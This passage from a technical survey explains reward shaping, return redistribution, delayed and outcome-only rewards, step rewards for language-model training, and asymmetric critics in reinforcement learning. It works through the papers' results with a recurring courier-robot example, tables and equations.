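Forbes and colleagues then generalised PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back:

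$$F'_t=F_t-\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i.$$

Here $m_{t,i}$ is the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent loses at step $t$. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent cannot lose a bonus before receiving it. With a delay of one step, the agent in the example receives 1, −1 and −2 on the new-square route and 1, −2 and 0 on the old-square route, so both still total zero. Forbes and colleagues also prove that every potential-based bonus satisfying the boundary condition is a case of GRM.

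A practical difficulty is that steady small bonuses followed by a large loss can teach the agent that the end of an episode is bad, which is unhelpful when the goal is there. The normalised versions therefore subtract the average bonus from each payment. The table shows how many steps the agents needed per DoorKey episode after training, using these versions:

| Novelty bonus | γ = 0.99, α = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
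|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | did not learn | did not learn |
| Unconverted | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end (PBIM) | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The unconverted bonus did little harm where the agent gains nothing by waiting, but added more than 20 steps per episode where waiting earns more bonus. PBIM removed only some of these extra steps, although the fast policy is optimal under it. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a long delay before the agent loses the bonus keeps it exploring but also hides from it that the bonus is worthless in the end. Without normalisation, the agent trained with PBIM did not learn the task at all in the two settings with $\gamma=0.995$. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, with 16 copies of the environment in parallel, so the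 small differences in the table mean little.

### Letting the total depend on actions

Taking bonuses back becomes much harder in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ for the bonus, taking back a one-point bonus from the first step at the end of the longest episode means subtracting $0.99^{-4500}$, more than $10^{19}$. The agent quickly learned to stand still and never scored.

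They argue that the boundary condition is stricter than necessary. If the bonus is a second copy of the true reward, all returns double and the best policies stay the same. Yet the total bonus depends on the agent's actions, so no potential that satisfies the condition can produce it. The bonus only needs to keep the best actions tied with each other and every other action behind them.

Their method, ADOPS, checks this at each step and corrects the bonus where necessary. It needs separate estimates for the true reward (subscript $E$) and the bonus (subscript $I$). $V_E$ and $V_I$ are what the current policy can expect of each from the current state, $V_I(s')$ is the expected bonus from the next state, and $Q_E$ is the expected true return after the action in question. The method compares the policy's total with the action's total:

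$$\Omega=(V_E+V_I)-\big(Q_E+F+\gamma V_I(s')\big).$$

If the action is worse than the policy on true reward ($Q_E<V_E$), ADOPS adds $\min(0,\Omega-\epsilon)$ to the bonus, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds $\max(0,\Omega)$.

For example, suppose $V_E=5$ and $V_I=2$, for a total of 7, and an action has $Q_E=4$. If the action brings 2.5 in present and future bonuses, its total is 6.5 and ADOPS leaves the bonus alone, even though 2.5 is larger than the policy's $V_I$ of 2. If the action brings 4 in bonuses, its total is 8 and ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 1. An action with $Q_E=6$ and no bonus has a total of 6, so ADOPS adds 1.

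Unlike PBIM, the method works when episodes have no final step and when bonuses depend on future actions. Its guarantee instead assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. Because the critics that produce these estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version that starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases in the correction.

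All the agents in the experiment used random network distillation (RND), which gives a bonus for observations where one network cannot yet match the output of a fixed, random network. Each method had 20 runs, except GRM, which had 10, and PBIM, which had one per version. GRM did worse than plain RND, even with a one-step delay, the best one found. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as its bonus faded, and they did not recover. The bonus was gone by the middle of training.

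ADOPS and ADOPES both ended above plain RND on average, but only the difference for ADOPES was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Forbes and colleagues compared three versions of their method with RND, and a simple correction for three comparisons would raise this p-value to about 0.11. The evidence for an advantage over PIES is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions. ADOPS seems to avoid the damage the earlier conversions did on this game, but the evidence that it improves on an unprotected bonus is weak.

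### Scoring what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give a different reason not to take bonuses back. What an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next, so a bonus for gathering information should not vanish when the episode ends. They therefore apply potentials to the learning process itself.

Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state consists of the environment's state and everything the agent has seen since training began. A whole learning algorithm is then a policy, since it turns this history into the next action. The value of such a state has two parts. One is the value of being in that place given only what the agent knew at the start, and the other is how much its experience since then adds. Hours in front of a noisy TV add many observations but no value, because they do not help the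 agent earn more. The bonus has the usual form, with a potential that scores the history $h_t$:

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Lidayan and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers meta-learning, where an outer system searches for a good learning algorithm. A bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best on average over the tasks it may face, and no other form is safe in every case. In their test, a learner had ten pulls on two slot machines, one that paid 10% of the time and one that paid 90%. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid first. Using this potential helped the outer system find the best strategy sooner. Adding the same number directly to the reward produced learners that stuck with the first machine to pay, even when it was the worse one.

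In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy, the second guarantee also requires that the potential is bounded and never falls during training. Then for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward is less than $\varepsilon$ worse than the truly best one. Over an episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potential at the end, which the agent can still raise by learning something new. But because the potential is bounded and never falls, its increases eventually become too small to justify a policy that is worse by $\varepsilon$ or more. The theorem does not determine when this happens. Until then, the bonus may favour a worse policy, which is how it encourages exploration.

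For example, suppose that one of 100 levers gives a reward and the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $k$ levers tried, the bonus is $0.9(k+1)-k$ for a new lever and $0.9k-k$ for an old one, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more than an old one. After the agent has tried all 100 levers, the bonus is −10 for every pull, so it no longer affects the choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the lever that gives a reward. Agents with a direct bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between that lever and others.

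The choice of potential also mattered in Mountain Car, where a car must first back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A direct bonus for distance from the valley floor taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. An ordinary potential based on the current distance was safe but did not help, possibly because the car lost points whenever it rolled back. A potential based on a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far never falls, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner with it.

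Curiosity bonuses do not meet the conditions, because prediction error goes up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting each bonus into two parts. The first is a potential equal to the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached on a fixed set of examples. The second is an ordinary state potential that is high where a fixed model predicts badly. Watching a noisy TV cannot raise the accuracy forever, and staying in a state with a high potential gives the agent no lasting gain.

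### Potentials from somebody else's records

One can estimate a potential from records of earlier behaviour, for example by computing the value of each state, instead of designing it. These estimates can be badly wrong if whoever acted in the records saw information that the learner will not see. The hidden information then influences both the recorded action and its result, which statisticians call confounding.

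*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* gives the example of a walking robot that can be stable or unstable. At each step, a hidden condition determines which step size keeps an unstable robot from stumbling. The demonstrators who produced the records could sense this condition, but the learner cannot.

| Source of the estimate | Value when unstable | Value when stable | Potential gained by becoming stable |
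|---|---|---|---|
| True values for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Records of a skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records of a clumsy demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper bound from both | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. The last row comes from a method that gives up on the exact value and computes a ceiling for it. The records show what followed action $a$ only in the cases where the demonstrator chose it. For all other cases, the method assumes the best conceivable result, which is the largest possible reward $b$ followed by the best possible next state:

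$$\bar V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[P(a\mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\bar V_{h+1}(s')]\big)+P(\text{not }a\mid s)\big(b+\max_{s'}\bar V_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

$P$, $\tilde R$ and the average over next states come directly from the records, and $h$ counts the steps. If there are several sets of records, each gives a valid ceiling, and the method uses the lowest.

The courier's human driver could feel which parcels rattled and handed over only the sturdy ones fast, earning +10 each time. These records make the door seem worth 10, although a robot without labels can average only 4. The ceiling for a fast handover is also $0.5\times10+0.5\times10=10$, so it doesn't correct the estimate. Suppose a second driver hands over only the fragile parcels fast. These records give a ceiling of $0.5\times(-10)+0.5\times10=0$ for fast handovers and $0.5\times4+0.5\times10=7$ for careful ones. The ceiling for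 the door is therefore 7, which makes the second driver's records more useful because 7 is closer to the 4 that the robot can average.

Any potential on states leaves the best policy unchanged, so a biased one mainly slows learning. An estimate that is too high is better than one that is too low because the paper's learning algorithm explores by treating untried options optimistically and caps its value estimates at the potential. If the cap is below the true value, the algorithm could miss a good option. If the potential is never below the true value, the proven limit on the reward lost during learning grows with the fifth power of the episode length for actions that the potential helps to rule out, and with the sixth power for the rest.

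In simulations on windy grids, one demonstrator had crossed a lava field by moving only when the air was still, but the records did not include the wind. Potentials computed directly from these records drew the learner towards the lava and slowed it down, while the causal ceiling led it to the safe route. On an open grid without lava, the ceiling had no advantage over the biased potentials. The method assumes that the hidden condition is redrawn at every step, as the wind is in these grids. The proof does not cover a hidden fact that persists and affects several decisions in a row, such as the contents of a parcel the courier can still decline.

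## Assigning a late outcome to the actions that caused it

So far, the depot has scored every parcel separately. Suppose it instead gives the robot only the day's total for ten unlabelled parcels, and the robot hands the first nine over fast. Each of the nine adds or subtracts 10 points at random, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9}\times10=30$. For the tenth parcel, a careful handover is only 4 points better than a fast one on average. To measure that difference with a standard error of 2, the robot needs about 475 days of each choice. With a separate reward for each parcel, 25 handovers of each kind would be enough.

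The best policy is the same in both cases, because the day's total is the sum of the separate rewards. But credit assignment, working out which actions were responsible for a reward, has become harder. Because the ten handovers are alike, the robot can recover much of the loss. If it flips a coin at every door and fits a straight line to the day's total against the number of careful handovers, about 50 days give the same precision.

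### Paying for changes in the forecast

In 2019, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, in *RUDDER*, used a neural network in a similar way for long episodes. Their method, return redistribution, has four steps:

1. Store complete episodes with their final returns.
2. Train a network with a memory to predict the final return after every step, from the history up to that step.
3. For each step, pay the agent the change in the prediction.
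4. When the episode ends, pay the difference between the actual return and the last prediction.

Let $g_t$ be the prediction after action $a_t$, with $g_{-1}=0$, and let $G$ be the return of an episode whose last action is $a_T$. The payments are

$$r'_t=g_t-g_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t=0,\dots,T,\qquad r'_{T+1}=G-g_T,$$

and they add up to $G$ whatever the network predicts.

Suppose the courier robot usually hands parcels over fast, and the predictor has learned what each kind of handover is worth on average. A careful handover then raises the prediction by 4, and a fast one leaves it unchanged. The random damage to the other parcels goes into the final reward, so the robot can compare 4 with 0 at the handover without noise. But the predictor had to learn these numbers from the same noisy totals. The method helps because the predictor learns them by ordinary supervised learning on finished episodes,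 where it can generalize across similar events.

Giving a predictor more information does not always make it more helpful. If each parcel has a label that the robot reads and later forgets, the prediction moves by 10 points as soon as the robot reads the label. A careful handover then changes the prediction by −6 for a sturdy parcel and by +14 for a fragile one. The average change is still 4, but the robot can no longer tell the parcels apart at the door, so this difference brings back some of the noise.

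Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the ideal reward for a step averages $q(s_t,a_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, where $q$ is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following the current policy. The rewards after the next one then average zero, whatever the agent does now. The agent can therefore rank the actions in a state by the average reward that immediately follows each.

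These redistributed rewards are also a form of potential-based shaping without discounting. The potential is the latest prediction, set to zero before the first step and after the last, and it depends on the history instead of the state. At any step, the remaining shaping bonuses add up to minus the previous prediction, which the next action cannot change. Redistribution therefore preserves which policies are optimal, however bad the predictor is, and it gives the policy no new information to act on.

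### When the predictor is wrong

Suppose the predictor has wrongly learned that a careful handover lowers the total by 2, perhaps because the robot happened to be careful on unlucky days. The robot then gets −2 at the door and, on average, an extra 6 at the end of the day. If it learns from the sum of all rewards until the evening, careful handovers are still 4 points better, but that sum again includes the whole day's noise. If it learns only from the reward at the door, it learns to hand over fast and loses 4 points per parcel.

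The guarantee about optimal policies does not cover a learner that ignores later rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe versions of their method that estimate the rewards still to come. They acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that training converges to an optimal policy.

The last state also often contains everything that determines the reward, such as a count of broken parcels. The network can then predict the reward accurately at the end without using the earlier actions, and nearly all of the reward goes to the last step. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between successive steps. They also prefer a network with a memory, because one that makes a fresh prediction from each state often changes its forecast when nothing relevant has happened, which produces a spurious reward.

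PPO with reward redistribution learned faster than PPO without it on 32 of 52 Atari games and reached higher final scores on 29, a modest advantage overall. The gains were much larger on four games selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, where the reward comes about 200 frames after the first relevant action, redistribution raised the average score from 56 to 192. In Seaquest, it raised the average from 1,616 to 4,770. These averages come from three training runs per game.

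Later methods use simpler ways to divide the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a least-squares approach, which fits a reward to each state-action pair so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. The straight-line fit for the courier is a small example of this. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) explains another approach, uniform redistribution, which gives each pair the average return of all episodes that contain it.

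Uniform redistribution works badly when most episodes contain the same state-action pairs. If the courier flips a coin at each of ten identical doors to choose between a careful and a fast handover, nearly every day includes both. The average total is 20.02 for days with at least one careful handover and 19.98 for days with at least one fast one, so the estimated difference is 0.04, while the true difference is 4.

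### Rewards that pool several steps

Some environments give a reward every so often instead of once at the end. A traffic controller, for example, can hardly measure the effect of one change of the lights, but it can measure how long cars took to get through after they have passed. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that divide time into intervals of varying length. The agent gets one reward at the end of each interval, and that reward may depend on everything the agent did during the interval.

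The best action can then depend on what the agent has already done. If the depot gives a bonus for handing over both parcels of a pair in the same way, the right choice for the second parcel depends on how the first was handed over. Han and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward is past-invariant, meaning that if one way of finishing an interval is better than another after some beginning, it is also better after any other beginning of the same length. The courier's daily total satisfies this on average, since each handover adds its own points. Some contrived rewards satisfy the condition and still require a policy that depends on the past. Han and colleagues leave these aside and search only for policies that use the current state and the time since the interval began.

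An ordinary critic has trouble even with past-invariant rewards. Its input is the current state and action, but the reward at the end of the interval also reflects earlier actions. Many algorithms reuse old data, so some of those actions come from earlier versions of the policy, and the critic's estimate may be wrong for the current one. Han and colleagues therefore give the critic the whole interval so far, $\tau$, and split its estimate into two parts:

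$$Q(\tau,s_t,a_t)=H(\tau)+C(s_t,a_t).$$

$H$ accounts for the history and $C$ for the current step. Only $C$ depends on the action the agent is about to choose, so the policy learns from $C$ alone. After eight of the courier's ten parcels, $H$ would contain the points expected from those eight, and $C$ would compare the two possible handovers at the ninth door. Because $H$ and $C$ are simply added, they cannot represent an interaction between past and present, such as the bonus for matching handovers.

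Han and colleagues prove that, with a table of exact estimates for whole intervals, policy improvement never lowers the return, but the proof does not cover the split. In simulations of walking and reaching robots with one reward every 20 steps, agents with the split came close to an agent that received a reward at every step. They also did much better than agents with return redistribution or uniform redistribution. However, the return redistribution agents here used PPO, which does not reuse old data, and Han and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their slow learning.

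### Learning rewards from labels on whole episodes

If a pooled reward also depends on a hidden variable, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, the agent needs to know that variable as well as how much credit each action deserves. Early and colleagues infer both using only each trajectory's total return as a label. A network with a memory predicts the reward at each step from its memory and the current state and action. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted rewards add up to the total return. The agent then receives the predicted rewards, with the network's memory as an extra input. The memory lets the policy condition on more than the current state, as a reward machine does.

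Besides the tasks with a key and a timer, they built one where the treasure zone moves from side to side and one where time spent in a charging zone determines how much the treasure is worth. In a fifth, a simulated spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted returns, with the lander's returns on a different scale:

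| Task | Model without memory | Best model with memory on average |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving treasure | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lander | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Return redistribution needs a predictor that is accurate at every step, as another network from Early and colleagues shows. They trained it only to predict the final label, then computed step rewards as differences between its intermediate outputs. On the key task, it predicted returns slightly better than the model in the table, but its step-reward error was about ten times as large. On the timer task, its step-reward error was 101.8, compared with 0.07 for the model in the table.

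Agents that learned from the model in the table did nearly as well as agents with the true rewards and hidden variables, and did better on the timer and lander tasks, possibly because the model's memory was easier for the policy to use. Agents with the true rewards but no hidden variable did badly. The model was also robust to errors in the labels. In nearly every comparison, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels between trajectories before the model became as inaccurate as the memoryless model with perfect labels.

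A program produced all the labels, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with human ratings. In all five tasks, the hidden variable depends only on what the agent has done and how long it has been acting, unlike the contents of an unlabelled parcel.

### How much likelier an action made the outcome

Return redistribution forecasts one total, in which every later reward is mixed together. In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proposed assigning credit for each rewarding outcome separately. Their contribution coefficient measures how much likelier an outcome $u$ becomes if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, compared with acting as its policy $\pi$ usually does:

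$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{\Pr(u\mid s,a)}{\Pr(u\mid s)}-1=\frac{\Pr(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

If an outcome can occur several times in an episode, the probabilities in the first fraction become expected numbers of occurrences. The second fraction follows from Bayes' rule and is easier to learn. A network learns from finished episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the state and a later outcome.

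Suppose the courier hands over unlabelled parcels fast half the time and carefully otherwise. An unlabelled parcel breaks with probability 0.5 after a fast handover and never after a careful one, so a quarter of these parcels break. For the damage to a parcel, the coefficient of a fast handover is $0.5/0.25-1=1$ and the coefficient of a careful one is $0/0.25-1=-1$. Both coefficients are 0 for damage to any other parcel, because this handover did not affect that damage.

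The learning algorithm multiplies each later reward by these coefficients when it computes the policy update. If the coefficients are the true ones and the outcome $u$ contains everything needed to predict its reward, the update is correct on average. The objective stays the same, and only the noise in the update changes. Learned coefficients can bias the update.

An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, measures how an action affects the chance of reaching a later state, rather than the chance of a rewarding outcome. This can assign credit wrongly when states are detailed. For example, a careful handover of the first parcel takes longer, so the robot may reach the second door at a time that was possible only with that handover. The method then credits the handover with whatever the second parcel earns. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different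 state, essentially the same method reduces to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The update is still correct on average, but the other parcels' rewards again add noise to it.

One test used a corridor where the agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples with random rewards, and can finally open a door to a treasure if it has the key. Every later state shows whether the agent has the key, so the state-based method also credits picking up the key for the apple rewards. With 100 steps between key and door and the exact coefficients, the state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE, while the reward-based method solved the task almost immediately. With learned coefficients, the reward-based method still learned from fewer episodes than the alternatives. Its performance also stayed fairly stable as the corridor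 grew longer, while the other methods got worse.

Identifying an outcome by the size of its reward can also fail. Every broken parcel gives the courier −10, so an algorithm given only that number cannot tell which parcel broke. Performance dropped for this reason when Meulemans and colleagues gave one kind of apple the same value as the treasure. A version that learned features of the rewarding object performed much better. The experiments used small environments with few actions. Continuous rewards could bring back the original problem, because nearly every state might then have its own reward value.

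### How much harder it is to learn from outcomes alone

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many episodes an agent needs if it sees every state but only the total reward. For episodes of $H$ steps with a total between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with high probability, after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

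episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how complex the candidate value and reward functions are. The bound assumes that these candidates include the true functions, along with a further technical condition on how they fit together. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability, measures how varied the situations are that different policies can reach. It is the smallest number $c$ for which one fixed mix of situations at each step contains every situation at least $1/c$ times as often as any policy reaches it. With finitely many states and actions, it is at most the number of state-action pairs, because an even mix of all pairs achieves that.

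The bound on the number of episodes is only about $H$ times larger than the one for a known algorithm that receives the reward at every step. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bound, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by eight. Chen and colleagues get the same dependence on coverability, length and $\varepsilon$ when the only feedback is which of two trajectories someone prefers, as in RLHF, where a reward model learns from human judgments.

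Their algorithm chooses the reward model and the value function together. Among the pairs that fit the data well, it favours those that predict a high return, then tries the corresponding policy. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious approach of fitting a reward model to the totals first and then planning with it can fail even with unlimited data, because some errors in the first model can keep the agent from ever visiting the situations that would correct them.

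Learning from the outcome alone can also take exponentially more episodes than learning from the reward at each step. Chen and colleagues construct environments with two steps and known transitions, where the rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. An agent that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. If it sees only the sum of the rewards, the number of episodes needed to get within 0.1 grows exponentially with $d$.

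Summing rewards can hide information. Let $x$ measure how closely the agent's choice matches a hidden direction, minus a high threshold. Suppose the first step gives a reward of $x$ and the second gives $\max(0,-x)$. An agent that sees the first reward can tell immediately whether a choice is closer than the last one. The sum is $\max(0,x)$, which is zero for every choice below the threshold. In many dimensions nearly every choice falls below it, so an agent that sees only the sum has to search blindly. The upper bound still holds, because no small mix of situations covers so many different directions, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is very large.

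### Outcome and step rewards for language models

Language models often learn from outcomes alone. The model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) one at a time, and then a program checks the result. GRPO, a common training method, samples several attempts at the same task. If an attempt scores above the group's average, GRPO makes every token in it more likely, including those in a mistake the model later corrected.

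*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to reward single steps. People can label each step of a solution. VinePPO (2025) instead restarts the model from an intermediate step and samples several continuations. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed from before a step and 6 of 8 succeed from after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success by 0.5. This increase is a change in the forecast, as in return redistribution. GiGPO (2025) compares attempts that pass through the same state.

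Identical states rarely recur in free conversation, so Kang and colleagues developed another method. They built 180 scenarios in which two language models, each with private information, must agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch. She should present and Leo should check a slide if she can attend, but Leo should present if she can't. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one such fact, and no plan is right in both.

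The reward comes at the end. A program checks whether both models recorded the same workable plan, which counts for 0.8, and another language model checks whether the conversation supports it, which counts for 0.2. To assign credit, Kang and colleagues ask the trained model after each turn which plan it would record at that point. The potential is 0.25 if this plan works. It rises by a further 0.10 if the plan from the other version would not work here, but only once the deciding fact is known in both conversations. Suppose Leo first offers to take over and then learns whether Maya can attend:

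| Payment to Leo | Maya can attend | Maya cannot attend |
|---|---|---|
| After offering to take over | 0 | +0.25 |
| After learning the fact and choosing the right plan | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| After the final record, if both checks pass | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Leo earns 0.25 for a lucky guess in the right-hand column, but the last reward is lower by the whole potential, so the total is still 1. The checks use facts that Leo may not know yet. This is safe because the bonuses cancel, as with the depot's knowledge of the parcels.

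Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 384 conversations per method and tested it on 240 tasks:

| Training | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| GiGPO | 59 |
| PPO, reward at the end | 60 |
| GRPO, reward at the end | 63 |
| Step payments, shuffled between turns | 63 |
| Step payments | 68 |

Step rewards gave the best result, but only by five tasks over GRPO. The standard error of that difference is about ten tasks if the results are treated as independent samples. GRPO was also trained on only half as many scenarios, because it needs more attempts at each. Shuffling the step rewards between turns removed five of the eight tasks gained over PPO, as one would expect if the timing of the rewards mattered, but this difference is just as uncertain.

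Training on the outcome itself made a larger difference in a negotiation task, where the share of 86 test dialogues that ended in agreement rose from 36% to 60% with PPO and to 64% with step rewards. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 82.5% of the 240 coordination tasks without this training, so choosing a stronger model mattered far more there than any of these methods.

### Rewards revised after the fact

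These methods all assume that the outcome is known by the time the algorithm learns from the episode. If it is not, a developer can give a best guess at once and revise it as more information arrives. The depot could score a fast handover as 0, the average for fast handovers, and change this to +10 or −10 when it knows the parcel's condition. The learning algorithm has to keep a log of the delivery so that it can update the policy again with the new score.

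The policy may have changed by the time the final score arrives. If the robot updates its policy every hour and the score takes 30 days, the robot will have made 720 updates. The old log may then contain choices that the robot no longer makes, and correcting the rewards for those choices teaches it little about its current behaviour.

Somebody must therefore decide when a score is final. Suppose that by the deadline only half of the customers with broken parcels have complained, and the depot treats every other parcel as intact. The recorded scores for fragile parcels handed over fast then split evenly between +10 and −10, so a fast handover appears to be worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$ on average. A careful handover is worth only 4, so the robot learns to hand over every parcel fast, for a true average of 0. The depot has to wait until it knows of more than 60% of the breakages for careful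 handovers to score higher.

The depot can stop earlier if it knows how many complaints are still missing. If half are missing, a third of the fast handovers without a complaint have broken a parcel. The depot can then score each fast handover without a complaint as $\tfrac23\times10-\tfrac13\times10\approx3.3$ instead of 10. Fast handovers then average $0.75\times3.3-0.25\times10\approx0$, which is their true value. To estimate the share of missing complaints, the depot still has to follow some parcels until every complaint has arrived.

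Waiting longer can also add new consequences to the reward, such as whether the customer orders again next month. Unlike revising a guess about damage, adding repeat orders changes the objective, so the robot learns to pursue them as well.

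## Training with a critic that sees more than the policy

Shaping, return redistribution and revised scores all put what the depot learns late into the reward, where a mistake such as a wrong final potential can change the objective. The depot can instead leave the reward unchanged and give this knowledge to the critic in an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return. After each action, the algorithm computes the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

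In asymmetric actor-critic training, the critic receives information that the policy never gets. This is possible because the finished policy runs without the critic. The method is common in robotics because simulators can provide the true state. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), for example, a walking robot's critic gets the exact values of quantities that the policy has to estimate.

Suppose a courier without labels chooses between a fast and a careful handover with equal odds. It averages 2 points per parcel, so a critic that cannot see the parcel predicts 2 every time. An informed critic predicts 7 for a sturdy parcel, the average of 10 and 4, and −3 for a fragile one.

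| Delivery | Reward | Advantage, blind critic | Advantage, informed critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy, fast | +10 | +8 | +3 |
| Sturdy, careful | +4 | +2 | −3 |
| Fragile, fast | −10 | −12 | −7 |
| Fragile, careful | +4 | +2 | +7 |
| Average for fast | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Average for careful | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| Mean square | | 54 | 29 |

With either critic, careful handovers get a higher average advantage than fast ones, by the same margin, but the informed critic's advantages are less noisy. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a fast handover, the informed critic exactly halves the variance of each update. The robot then needs about half as many deliveries to learn the same thing, though its best policy still averages 4.

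The earlier potential of +5 and −5 gives the same advantages with a blind critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that this is Wiewiora's equivalence with a critic in place of the table of estimates.

### Why the average update stays correct

Each update multiplies the advantage by $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)$, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make action $a$ more likely after history $h$. Let $b(h,s)$ be the prediction that the algorithm subtracts from the return, called the baseline. For any history and hidden state, its average effect on the update is

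$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\,b(h,s)=b(h,s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)=b(h,s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

This works because the policy chooses actions using only $h$, so the hidden state does not affect the probability of each action given $h$. Even an inaccurate baseline does not bias the update.

Most algorithms also use the critic in a second way. They don't wait for the complete return, but add the critic's prediction for the next step to the reward just received. Now the prediction itself has to be right on average. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that it is if the critic estimates $V(h,s)$, the expected return $G$ given both the history and the state:

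$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid h]=\sum_s\Pr(s\mid h)\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid h,s]=\sum_s\Pr(s\mid h)\,V(h,s).$$

The argument uses the same two-stage averaging that justified the effective reward. The informed values, averaged over the hidden states, equal the values that a critic with only the history should learn, so the policy update is also the same on average.

### Critics that see only the state

Early asymmetric methods gave the critic the state without the history. But the return depends on both the state and the agent's future actions, and a policy with memory chooses those actions based on its history.

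Suppose the courier's labels are on the underside of the box, and turning a box over reduces the reward by 1 point. The courier turns the box over half the time. At the door, it hands the parcel over fast if it has read "sturdy", and carefully otherwise. Reading the label is worthwhile because the courier then averages 7 − 1 = 6 points instead of 4.

A critic that sees only the state predicts 7 for a sturdy parcel at the door, the average of 10 with the label read and 4 without, and 4 for a fragile one. These predictions are the same whether or not the courier has read the label, so only the cost of reading shows up at pick-up:

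| Choice at pick-up | Average one-step advantage, state only | Average one-step advantage, history and state |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label | −0.5 | +1 |
| Do not read it | +0.5 | −1 |

With the state-only critic, the courier learns to stop reading labels. Training on the complete return would avoid this error, because it uses the actual reward at the door instead of the critic's prediction.

Baisero and Amato's general proof uses two histories that leave the agent with the same belief about the state but lead to different actions. The state-only values have the same average after both histories, but the true values can differ, in which case at least one average is wrong. The problem can affect memoryless policies too. In one of their examples, a good state always shows "good" and a bad state shows "good" or "bad" at random. The state never changes, and the policy earns 1 point whenever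 it sees "good". After a first "good", the true value with $\gamma=0.9$ is 8.5, but the state-only values average 8.33 because they don't include the fact that the agent has already seen "good" and is certain to earn the next point.

The state-only value is often not well defined, because it depends on how likely each history is given the state, and this can change with the number of steps taken. Giving the critic that number as well solves this problem. Baisero and Amato leave open whether it also removes the bias, but the courier example shows that it doesn't, because the courier always reaches the door at the same step.

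They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each method. In two of the tasks, called Heaven-Hell, one exit gives +1 and another −1, and the agent has to visit a priest to find out which is which. Only the critic with both history and state produced a policy that solved these tasks. The state-only critic also failed on two tasks that required remembering a beacon's colour, though it did well on one of the eight. If an image shows the entire workspace, as in the robot tasks for which Pinto and colleagues proposed state-only critics, the policy in effect sees the state and the bias disappears.

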